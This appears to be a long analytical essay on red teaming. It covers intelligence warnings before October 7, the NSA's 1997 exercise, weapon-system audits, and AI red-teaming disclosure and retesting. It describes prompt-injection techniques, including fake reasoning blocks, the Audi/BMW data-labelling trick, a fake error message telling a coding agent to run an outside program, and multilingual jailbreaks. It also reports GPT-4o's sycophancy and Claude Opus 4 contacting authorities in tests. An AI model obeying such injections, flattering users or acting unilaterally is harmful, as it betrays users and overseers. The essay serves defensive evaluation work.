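Since the inquiry into the surprise attack of 1973, Israeli military intelligence has had a unit to argue against the agency's assessments. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* cites a report by Israel's Channel 12 that the unit's head warned about Hamas four times in the weeks before it attacked. He sent notes to senior military and political decision-makers on 21 and 26 September. He made the same case at an annual intelligence conference on the 26th and at a debate before the head of military intelligence on the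 27th.

The report relies on a letter that the officer wrote on 3 December, when he had an obvious interest in showing that he had been right. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures* also describes two written assessments that senior officials ignored, and says that the unit had shrunk to a handful of staff. However, it may rely on the same letter. Still, the officer gave exact dates and said that the notes had gone to many people, so the army could easily have shown that his account was false if he had made it up.

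His warning was also fairly general. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving closer and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering. That was a reason to raise the alert around Gaza, but not to expect a mass invasion on a particular morning. Others had more specific evidence. Hanauer and Connell (2024), in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, quote an email from "V", a non-commissioned officer in the signals intelligence unit 8200, who warned that Hamas had forces trained to carry out a known attack plan. A senior intelligence officer replied to V's warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me."

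Decision-makers had also received reassurances. Israel National News reports that two weeks before the attack the Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, said in a paper that Hamas's leaders in Gaza did not seek a military confrontation. Someone who read both papers in September could not have known which was right. The published accounts also don't record how often the devil's advocate had raised false alarms. A unit whose job is to disagree will often be wrong, and its readers may learn to discount it. This fits the experiments by Nemeth and colleagues, in which assigned dissenters influenced groups less than sincere ones did.

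Hanauer and Connell, who work at an American defence research institute, mainly blame leaders for clinging to their assumptions. They also say that Israeli intelligence had few processes that could credibly challenge an established view. According to the Center for Israel Education (2025), the army's own inquiry also found a lack of critical internal review. This seems odd, given that a unit existed for that purpose and had just issued four warnings. The unit could probably raise concerns without anyone having to answer them. Requiring senior officers to reply in writing, and to say what evidence would change their minds, would have taken little effort and might have forced someone to consider the general warning alongside V's specific one.

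The army was slow to reward the people who had been right, and junior analysts had to wait three years after October 7 to see whether speaking up was wise. In September 2026 it dismissed the Gaza Division's intelligence officer, who allegedly called detailed warnings "completely imaginary" (Swan 2026, *IDF dismisses Gaza Division intelligence officer over October 7 failures*). The following month, the chief of staff honoured an officer from Unit 8200, apparently the same V (Kempinski 2026, *IDF honors Unit 8200 officer who warned before Oct. 7*).

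### Why the Pentagon listened in 1997

Lieutenant General Kenneth Minihan, director of the National Security Agency (NSA), knew that intruders often got into American military networks and that few senior officers cared. He proposed that the next Eligible Receiver, an annual exercise of the Pentagon's Joint Staff, include a real attack on the Pentagon's computers. It took him a year to get permission (Kaplan, 2016, *Inside the NSA's Shockingly Successful Simulated Hack of the U.S. Military*).

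On 9 June 1997, a red team of 25 NSA officials began an attack using only equipment and software that anyone could buy. They entered the National Military Command Center on the first day and finished within four days. When they had trouble with the Joint Staff's intelligence directorate, one member phoned the office, said he was from the IT department, and asked for the password, which the person who answered gave him.

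Kaplan says that the red team penetrated the defence establishment's entire network. John Hamre, who became deputy secretary of defense that July, was more careful in a 2003 interview, Frontline's *john hamre*. He put the red team's success at a tenth of one per cent, which was still enough to take over a network. He also said that the attack on the Pentagon's computers really happened, but guessed that the attack on the power grid was a theoretical argument.

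Several things made this finding hard to ignore. The red team's chief, Captain Michael Sare, came to the briefing with photographs of password lists from the rubbish and recordings of officers reading their passwords to strangers. Slides by the Joint Chiefs of Staff showed that all the attacks had used common hacking tools, so nobody could object that a real enemy would lack the means. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs had ordered the exercise himself, and Hamre, who had the power to act on the finding, was in the room. Hamre had distrusted the NSA, and had complained of a headache when Minihan briefed him on the subject before the exercise. This time he asked who was in charge of fixing the problem, and nobody could tell him.

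His question turned an alarming briefing into a specific task, which was to put someone in charge. John Campbell, the general chosen, says in the Atlantic Council's *Lessons From Our Cyber Past* (2012) that the new task force probably would not have survived the negotiations between the armed services without "top cover" from Hamre and the director of the Joint Staff. The Navy, for example, objected that Air Force officers would hold both top positions, according to the National Security Archive's *Joint Task Force Computer Network Defense 20 Years Later* (2019).

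The task force started work at the end of 1998, and a series of successor organisations led to United States Cyber Command in 2010. The exercise alone may not have been enough to prompt these changes. In early 1998 real intruders got into Pentagon networks, in an incident known as Solar Sunrise, and the response had the same problems that the exercise had exposed. Red teams can't count on a real attack to confirm their findings within months.

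Minihan also told Sare to cut one line from the draft briefing, which said the team had cracked the chairman's own password, because it would needlessly annoy a four-star general. The omission probably helped, since the audience had plenty of other evidence. But a red team that leaves out whatever might embarrass the boss can easily leave out something important.

The government acted on the findings without publishing them. Martelle (2018), in *Eligible Receiver 97*, reports that Sare and the team's chief targeting officer were still trying to get the records declassified more than twenty years later. The officer had hoped to use the exercise to teach people outside the government about their weaknesses, but he said "politics and agendas" had blocked most of the effort.

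### The testers who felt something was off

OpenAI's testers had much weaker evidence in April 2025, when the company was preparing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI gave its account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The automated evaluations generally looked good, as did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. But some of the experts who talk to each model before launch said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They worried mainly about tone and style, and no tester explicitly reported sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them.

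OpenAI decided to launch, and completed the release on 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday the 27th the company could see something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's A/B tests also include those ratings, so a model that had learned to please users was likely to pass. The company had researchers working on related problems, but its launch process did not include a test for sycophancy.

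Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the experts. OpenAI agreed that it had made the wrong call and said it would treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was a proxy measure or a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good.

The decision is easier to criticise with hindsight. Testers may often feel uneasy about a new model's tone, and a company that stopped every time might never release anything. OpenAI doesn't say in its account how often such worries turn out to be justified. But it could have taken a few more days to find out what the testers had noticed, an option it omits when it presents the choice as one between launching and withholding the model. If the testers had asked the model to comment on a series of terrible plans, they might have come back with transcripts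 as persuasive as Sare's recordings.

### The report from Arlington

In October 2024 a group of AI researchers attacked several companies' products at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers chose them from the 30 highest scorers in an online qualifying round. The nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran that round with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. The attackers in Arlington also had to judge whether NIST's own list of AI risks was a useful guide to red teaming.

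The organisers' report was never published. Wired broke the story in August 2025, and The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* summarises it. The teams found 139 new ways around the products' safeguards. For example, attackers could get instructions for joining terrorist groups from Meta's Llama model by asking in Russian, Gujarati, Marathi or Telugu. The attackers also thought parts of NIST's list were too vague to use. A participant's blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), confirms that "the report we wrote" was never published and notes that this was in January 2025, the month Donald Trump returned to office.

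The reason is less certain. Several people told Wired that officials had held the report back to avoid a conflict with the incoming administration. One participant suspected hostility to work on diversity, and another theory was that the government had shifted its focus to weapons of mass destruction. A former NIST employee said that such studies had also been very difficult to release under President Biden, so the change of president may not be the whole explanation. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

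Representatives of the companies attended the exercise, so the people who could fix the products may have learned about many of the weaknesses anyway. The public and other developers lost more. A company that had built a product on Llama could not learn from the report that Llama's safeguards were weak in Gujarati. NIST's critics lost evidence about its list of risks just before the new administration's AI action plan, published in July 2025, called for revising the list and for much the same kind of red teaming. Even in October 2025, Kennedy and colleagues referred only to "an undisclosed U.S. government partner".

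### When the red team is software

Automation should make unrecorded findings rarer. The San Juan dispute was over what an airline manager had said and whether Dzakovic had orders to leave it out of his report. When the attacker is a model, software can store every prompt, reply and verdict for almost nothing, and an investigator can read them years later without relying on anyone's memory.

A decision-maker will read a page or two at most, so a complete log is not much use to them. The FAA's headquarters had the red team's reports for years. An automated run may produce millions of lines, so a person or another model has to choose what goes into the summary. If the summary gives only a success rate, an executive may never see the one attack that emptied a customer's account.

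Nobody can intimidate an attacker model into dropping a finding, but the people who run it are as vulnerable as Dzakovic's witness. They choose the goals, write the summary and decide when to stop, so a manager who wants better news can put pressure on them. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o also suggests that good results on automated tests can make it easier to dismiss a tester's concerns when they rest only on a feeling that something is wrong.

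The company also owns the logs, so it can restrict who reads them, delete them after a month or never mention the test. Outsiders learned about most of the human cases because a participant was unhappy enough to act. Van Riper stepped down and wrote his memo, Dzakovic made a formal disclosure, the Israeli officer wrote a letter, and people who worked on the Arlington exercise talked to Wired. An attacker model that finds the same problem will go on to its next scenario without alerting anyone outside the company.

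Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 sometimes emailed journalists or the police in tests where it discovered serious wrongdoing and had instructions to act boldly. But a developer would normally prevent an attacker model from contacting journalists, which is sensible because the model may misunderstand what it has found.

A human whistleblower can also be mistaken, and investigators did not uphold several of Dzakovic's allegations. Full logs would have been a better way to settle them if somebody outside the FAA had held a copy. Competitions already share some data this way. NIST says that its AI centre will receive data from one of Gray Swan's red-teaming contests, including the attack strategies that participants submitted. A developer could likewise deposit the logs of its automated runs with a government institute, though it would have to trust the institute with working attacks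 on its products. A less risky safeguard would be to tell the institute about each planned run beforehand, so that it could at least notice a missing result.

Software could also send any confirmed attack above a certain severity to the head of security and the board's safety committee at the same time, so that no middle manager could hold it back. This would work only while the company kept the threshold unchanged, so the committee, not the product team, should have to approve any change.

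### What laboratories and outside testers publish

Developers describe their tests in system cards, the documents they publish with major new models. The cards contain some unwelcome results. For example, OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra includes Apollo Research's figures on how often the model suspected it was being tested, and its card for GPT-5.6 gives GPT-Red's success rates.

A success rate per attempt measures how often an attack worked under one set of rules. Customers can't learn from it which data the attack could steal, whether anyone inside the company wanted to delay the launch, or what the company left out. Readers know that Anthropic withheld some of Claude Haiku 4.5's results only because Anthropic chose to say so.

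System cards can also miss changes between launches. In its account of the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI says it publishes cards for "big new launches". It had considered the April update fairly subtle, did not announce it proactively, and gave too little information in the release notes. It promised to explain known limitations when announcing future updates, even small ones.

Outside testers could fill some of these gaps if they were free to publish, which depends mostly on how they got access. Anyone can test a downloadable model and describe the results, as Dreadnode did with Llama Scout. A contractor with access to an unreleased model has usually signed a confidentiality agreement. Government institutes are more independent, but CyberScoop reported on American and British tests of OpenAI's products in 2025 from a blog post by OpenAI, so the public learned the findings from the company being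 tested.

Researchers without any agreement also risk being sued or losing their accounts, because a company's terms of use may forbid the attacks they want to try. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that developers should promise not to do either to good-faith researchers.

Some delay before publication is reasonable because a working attack can hurt people if it becomes public before the developer has fixed the weakness. For this reason, security researchers customarily tell the developer first and publish later. A contract between a laboratory and an outside tester could set a date, perhaps 90 days after the report, from which the tester may publish without permission. The laboratory could ask the tester to remove details that would let a stranger repeat the attack, but it should not be able to veto the conclusion.

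### What the law can compel

The European Union's AI Act most directly addresses the failure to write findings down. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those classed as carrying "systemic risk", to conduct and document adversarial tests and to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Office can request the technical documentation, which must describe the red teaming, but the Act gives the public no right to read it. Companies that sign the Act's accompanying code of practice send the Office a report on each such model. They publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risk, and they may leave out sensitive commercial information.

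California relies more on publication. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Before releasing a new frontier model, a large developer must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The developer may remove trade secrets and security details if it describes what kind of material it removed and why. The act also prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

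The word "catastrophic" excludes many findings, because SB 53 uses it for risks such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than a billion dollars in damage. An attack that redirects one football camp's registration fees would not count, and a model that flatters its users into bad decisions probably wouldn't either. Developers may still describe such findings in a system card, but the law doesn't require them to.

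SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. A developer may not punish employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a superior with power to investigate. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report inside the company. The law would help someone in Dzakovic's position, but it does not protect outside contractors or employees who go to a newspaper. As software does more of the attacking, fewer employees may know enough about the results to make a protected report.

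Regulators can also demand documents that no disclosure law covers. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation of possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the subpoenas sought documents about safety incidents and safeguards ("FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents", October 2026). Axios reported that the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month ("The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe", October 2026).

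Investigators can subpoena findings that a company would never have volunteered, and complete logs give them far more to read than Dzakovic's trip reports did. But a regulator has to suspect something before it asks, and by then customers may already have been harmed. Companies may also respond by deleting logs sooner or telling staff to discuss awkward results by phone. A duty to document the tests, like the EU's, makes that harder, though it can't force anyone to write frankly about what the tests mean.

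## Fixing what was found and testing again

Even when a finding reaches the right person, it changes nothing unless someone fixes the weakness. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, an October 2018 report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes an American weapon programme that had fixed only 1 of the 20 flaws found in an earlier assessment. Testers used the same flaws to take control of the system again. GAO's auditors had reviewed security tests of selected weapon systems from 2012 to 2017 and interviewed officials from nine weapon programmes.

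The programme's officials said they had found a solution, but nobody had put it in place, and they blamed a contractor's error. In another test, the team exploited ten flaws that earlier assessments had identified.

### Easy break-ins and confident officials

The testers rarely needed advanced methods. A team of two got into one system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several systems used commercial software that still had its default password, which the testers looked up on the internet. One team made a message appear on the operators' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue.

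The operators often failed to notice the intruders. One team worked undetected for several weeks. In another test, the alarm system identified the attack, but it always showed red, so the operators had learned to ignore it. When a third team forced a system to reboot, the operators did not suspect an attack because the system often crashed.

Many officials still told the auditors that their systems were secure, including some whose systems nobody had tested. Others dismissed bad results as unrealistic because the testers had more information and access than an enemy would. Testers and officials from the National Security Agency replied that an enemy would have more time and money, and that the extra information helped a short test imitate a capable attacker. That is a good answer for one team, which had only 41 hours with its system, when a determined enemy could spend months or years. It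 is weaker if the testers received information an enemy could never get.

The shortage of time also means that repairing all 20 flaws might not have made the weapon secure. Testers in a hurry take the easiest way in and leave the others unexplored. A retest that only repeats the old attacks would miss those other ways in.

GAO did not choose the nine programmes as a representative sample, and it noted that a programme may repair a flaw before the weapon enters service. Repairing one flaw out of 20 is therefore a bad case and does not show the usual rate.

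### The auditors return

Later audits give little reason to think the problem has gone away. In 2020 the Defense Department's inspector general followed up on what military commands had done about their red teams' findings. In June 2026 the inspector general still listed four of that audit's recommendations as open. The first asked the head of US Southern Command to rank the unrepaired weaknesses in red-team reports by risk, deal with the serious ones immediately, and put any that had to wait into an approved plan. The other three concerned the red teams' staffing, training and tools. Six years is a long time for the first recommendation to stay open, although that doesn't prove the command did nothing.

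The department has also cut the office that oversees its weapons testing. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to reduce its authorised civilian positions from 126 to 30, which he expected to save $300 million a year. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reports that staffing had recovered to 45 positions by that September. Hegseth later said of his wider reforms, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." This reasoning has some merit, since soldiers also face danger while they wait for a better weapon.

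But GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that, although the changes had streamlined some processes, the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173, for several reasons. In a critical letter that August, the Office of Senator Warren (2026) said the department had not yet acted on any of 13 recommendations on testing policy that GAO had made the previous December.

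Checking has also become harder for outsiders. By 31 July 2026 the testing office had taken all its unclassified annual reports off its website. POGO, the watchdog group that had objected to Wackenhut's contract, put copies online. The 2026 audit examined staffing and oversight, not individual flaws, so it does not show whether anyone repaired the other 19.

### Training as a repair

The weapon programme failed at the step where contractors had to install the fixes. Adversarial training removes that step because developers train the next model directly on the attacks.

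A fix to a model is harder to check than a fix to a conventional system. If an organisation changes a default password, anyone can confirm that the old one no longer works. Training only makes an attack on a model less likely to succeed, and nobody can yet confirm from the model's weights that the weakness is gone, so the developer has to attack the model again to find out.

Training also fixes only the model being trained. GPT-5.6's training doesn't protect a business that keeps using GPT-5.5. If the weakness is in the software around the model, as it partly was in ChatGPT Agent, an engineer still has to fix it and may forget to.

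A model may also learn too narrow a lesson. If nearly all the training attacks imitate the model's own reasoning, it could learn that it shouldn't follow instructions in search results, or it could learn only to distrust text that looks like reasoning. Either lesson would protect it from the attacker used in training, but an attacker who wrote a plausible invoice instead would get past a model that had learned only the second.

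This is overfitting to one's own attacker. Wallace and colleagues give it as a reason for building GPT-Red, warning that models trained on a limited set of attacks quickly overfit to those attacks' patterns and stay vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. Microsoft's small defender may be an example. It trained against an attacker that mostly wrote thrillers, then did poorly on human-written jailbreaks.

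There are some signs that GPT-5.6 learned the broader lesson. Wallace and colleagues published randomly chosen attacks, along with the responses of older models and GPT-5.6. In several, the planted text was disguised in different ways, but GPT-5.6 reasoned that it should ignore the text because it came from an untrusted tool. In another, a fake error message told a coding agent to change a project's checking script so that it would download and run an outside program. GPT-5.5 made the change, while GPT-5.6 ran the real checker and left the script alone. However, GPT-Red wrote all the attacks, so these examples don't show how GPT-5.6 would respond to other attackers.

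### GPT-5.6's results side by side

OpenAI's figures for how well GPT-5.6 resists attack vary widely. Most come from the paper or the announcement by Wallace and colleagues, but OpenAI gave the 23 per cent figure to MIT Technology Review.

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in scenarios kept out of training | 0.05% of attempts succeeded |
| GPT-Red's indirect prompt injections, in the rerun of the 2025 contest | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
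| Saved attacks from an attacker that specialised in fake reasoning | 4.1% succeeded |
| Some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks | Under 23% succeeded |
| Held-out attacks, scenarios and one held-out type of work | GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% |
| Human attacks from the 2025 contest | None succeeded, after a correction to one verdict |

The results differ partly because the first two rows count every attempt, while the fourth counts only attacks that OpenAI had picked for their strength. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an attacker writes 10,000 attacks, of which 100 are strong and succeed 23 per cent of the time, while the rest never work. The success rate is 23 per cent among the strong attacks but only 0.23 per cent overall, and a developer could truthfully advertise either figure.

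The type of attack also matters. A direct injection often conflicts with a clear order from the developer, such as never revealing a PIN. An indirect injection is probably harder to resist, because the model has to use the facts in a stranger's document while ignoring any orders in it. The first row is therefore more relevant to a company whose chatbot guards a secret, and the second to one whose agent reads email from strangers.

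The held-out results are the best evidence on overfitting. OpenAI kept three kinds of material out of GPT-5.6's training. The first was the stronger half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks, ranked by how often each worked against a defender over several trials. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. The second was one dataset from each broad area, such as web search. The third was all agentic coding, in which a model edits files and runs commands to build software.

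Training on the weaker attacks makes the test demanding, because if GPT-5.6 had only memorised those attacks, it should have done badly on stronger ones it had never seen. The drawback is that OpenAI does not use its best attacks to repair GPT-5.6, although it could train a later model on them.

But the split separates attacks by strength, not by idea. A clumsy piece of fake reasoning could go into training and a polished one into the test, so a model could do well without being tested on a new kind of attack. The held-out datasets and the coding tasks are better tests of unfamiliar situations. GPT-5.6 still resisted more than half the time on those, which is good evidence that it learned something general, though that rate is far below 99.95 per cent.

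Some of the remaining failures may not be successful attacks, because Wallace and colleagues report the defender's success rate, which may also fall when the defender leaves the user's task unfinished or the grader makes a mistake. Grading errors can hide successful attacks too. If the reported attack success rate is 0.05 per cent, a judge that missed just one successful attack in every 2,000 attempts would have missed half of them.

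GPT-5.6 resisted all the human attacks of 2025, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because nobody had adapted those attacks to GPT-5.6. The result is reassuring about old attacks circulating online, just as it would have been reassuring to find all 20 of the weapon's known flaws repaired.

The comparison with older models is simpler because OpenAI ran the same attacks on each. More than 90 per cent of the strongest attacks worked on GPT-5, released in August 2025, compared with under 23 per cent on GPT-5.6. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2 per cent of fake-reasoning attacks, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9 per cent. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injections, GPT-5.6 failed a sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. Training on GPT-Red's attacks very likely helped a great deal, although GPT-5.6 also differs from the older models in other ways.

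### A model that does less

A developer can make a model harder to attack by training it to refuse anything unusual, just as a navy could make a ship's computers much harder to hack by switching them off. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that "a model that does less is naturally harder to attack."

Wallace and colleagues say they tested GPT-5.6's general abilities and whether it refused legitimate requests. They report that its general abilities were unaffected, and conclude that it became better at resisting malicious instructions without refusing legitimate ones by default. This is plausible because a defender that abandoned the user's task during training earned no reward.

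OpenAI did not give figures for these checks in the announcement or the paper, so a customer cannot tell how large a decline they would have detected. Users often want a model to follow instructions in a document, such as the installation steps for a piece of software. The most likely problem is that a model trained on thousands of malicious files skips a legitimate step, and a general test of mathematics or programming might not reveal such a narrow failure.

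### What persistence does to a low rate

A failure rate of 0.05 per cent means that one attack attempt in 2,000 succeeds on average. If each attempt has probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For 1,000 attempts at 0.05 per cent, that is 1 − 0.9995^1,000, or about 39 per cent.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
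|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99.3% |
| 4% | 34% | 98% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The Decoder makes the same point about the indirect injections, saying that about 3.8 per cent still work. At that rate, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 18 independent attempts. The Pentagon's testers had a similar objection to judging security by how quickly an attack succeeds. One official told GAO that there is no meaningful difference between cracking a password in a few hours and in a few days if the enemy has months.

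Real attempts are not independent, however, and the calculation can be wrong in either direction. It overstates the danger if a model's weaknesses are concentrated in a few places. Consider three imaginary models that each fail 0.05 per cent of the time on average:

- The first has a 0.05 per cent chance of failing on any attempt, in every scenario. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts at one scenario has a 39 per cent chance of success.
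- The second fails 5 per cent of the time in one scenario out of 100, and never in the others. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts at a randomly chosen scenario has about a 1 per cent chance, because persistence helps only in a scenario that has the weakness.
- The third always fails in one scenario out of 2,000, and never in the others. Making 1,000 attempts at one random scenario is no better than making one, so the chance stays at 0.05 per cent.

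An attacker who tries 1,000 different random scenarios once each has about a 39 per cent chance of success against all three models. A thief who will take anybody's data can therefore keep trying new targets until an attack works, even though one particular company's data may be out of reach.

The calculation understates the danger when the attacker can see its earlier results and learn from them. In one of GPT-Red's attacks, the target had to name the first European car brand in a message. GPT-Red put "Audi" in a block labelled as raw data, followed it with "BMW" in a block labelled as the message, and wrote a program to try five versions of the trick five times each. Four versions fooled the target every time, and the fifth fooled it only once. GPT-Red then submitted one of the reliable versions. Its next attempt was much more likely to work than its first, because it now knew which wording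 to use.

An attacker who finds a reliable wording can also share it, and thousands of people may then succeed on their first attempt. With an indirect injection, the attacker may not need to try again, because every agent that reads the same web page gives the attack another chance.

Defenders can hinder persistent attackers by limiting how often they can try, closing suspicious accounts and watching for repeated failures. But these protections work only if somebody responds to the warnings. At the Pentagon, system logs had recorded several of the testers' intrusions, but the operators never read the logs.

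What counts as one attempt also matters. In the contest rerun, GPT-Red could practise on the target before submitting an attack, so a single scored attempt may have taken many messages. A real attacker who had to practise that much on a monitored account might be caught before finishing.

### How to run the retest

Developers who have just fixed a model naturally want it to pass, so they should set the terms of the retest before anyone sees a result.

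1. Repeat every attack that worked before. Record which ones still work and name a person responsible for each, so that nobody can lose 19 repairs without noticing.
2. Bring in a fresh attacker that supplied none of the training attacks, preferably a model from another company. Let it practise on the repaired model, because an attacker that only replays saved attacks cannot adapt.
3. Use scenarios that were absent from training, including at least one whole type of work. Someone outside the training team should choose them.
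4. Pay people to attack the repaired model, show them its replies, and give them time to revise their attacks. If they find a new trick, have a machine produce variations on it, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red, to see whether the repair covers more than the original wording.
5. Give the model ordinary work as well, including documents with instructions that it ought to follow. Publish how often it refuses or leaves the work unfinished, next to the same figures from before the repair.
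6. State the number of scenarios, the number of attempts at each, and how much practice the attacker gets before an attempt counts. Report the success rate per attempt and the share of scenarios in which any attempt worked.
7. Make enough attempts to support the claim. If n independent attempts all fail, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. A thousand failures in a row therefore support a claim of less than 0.3 per cent, and a claim of less than 0.05 per cent needs about 6,000. Spread them over many scenarios, because 6,000 attempts at one scenario reveal almost nothing about the others.
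8. Replace any test attack that later goes into training. The model's next result on that attack will show whether it learned the answer, and the developer will need a new attack to find out whether it learned anything else.
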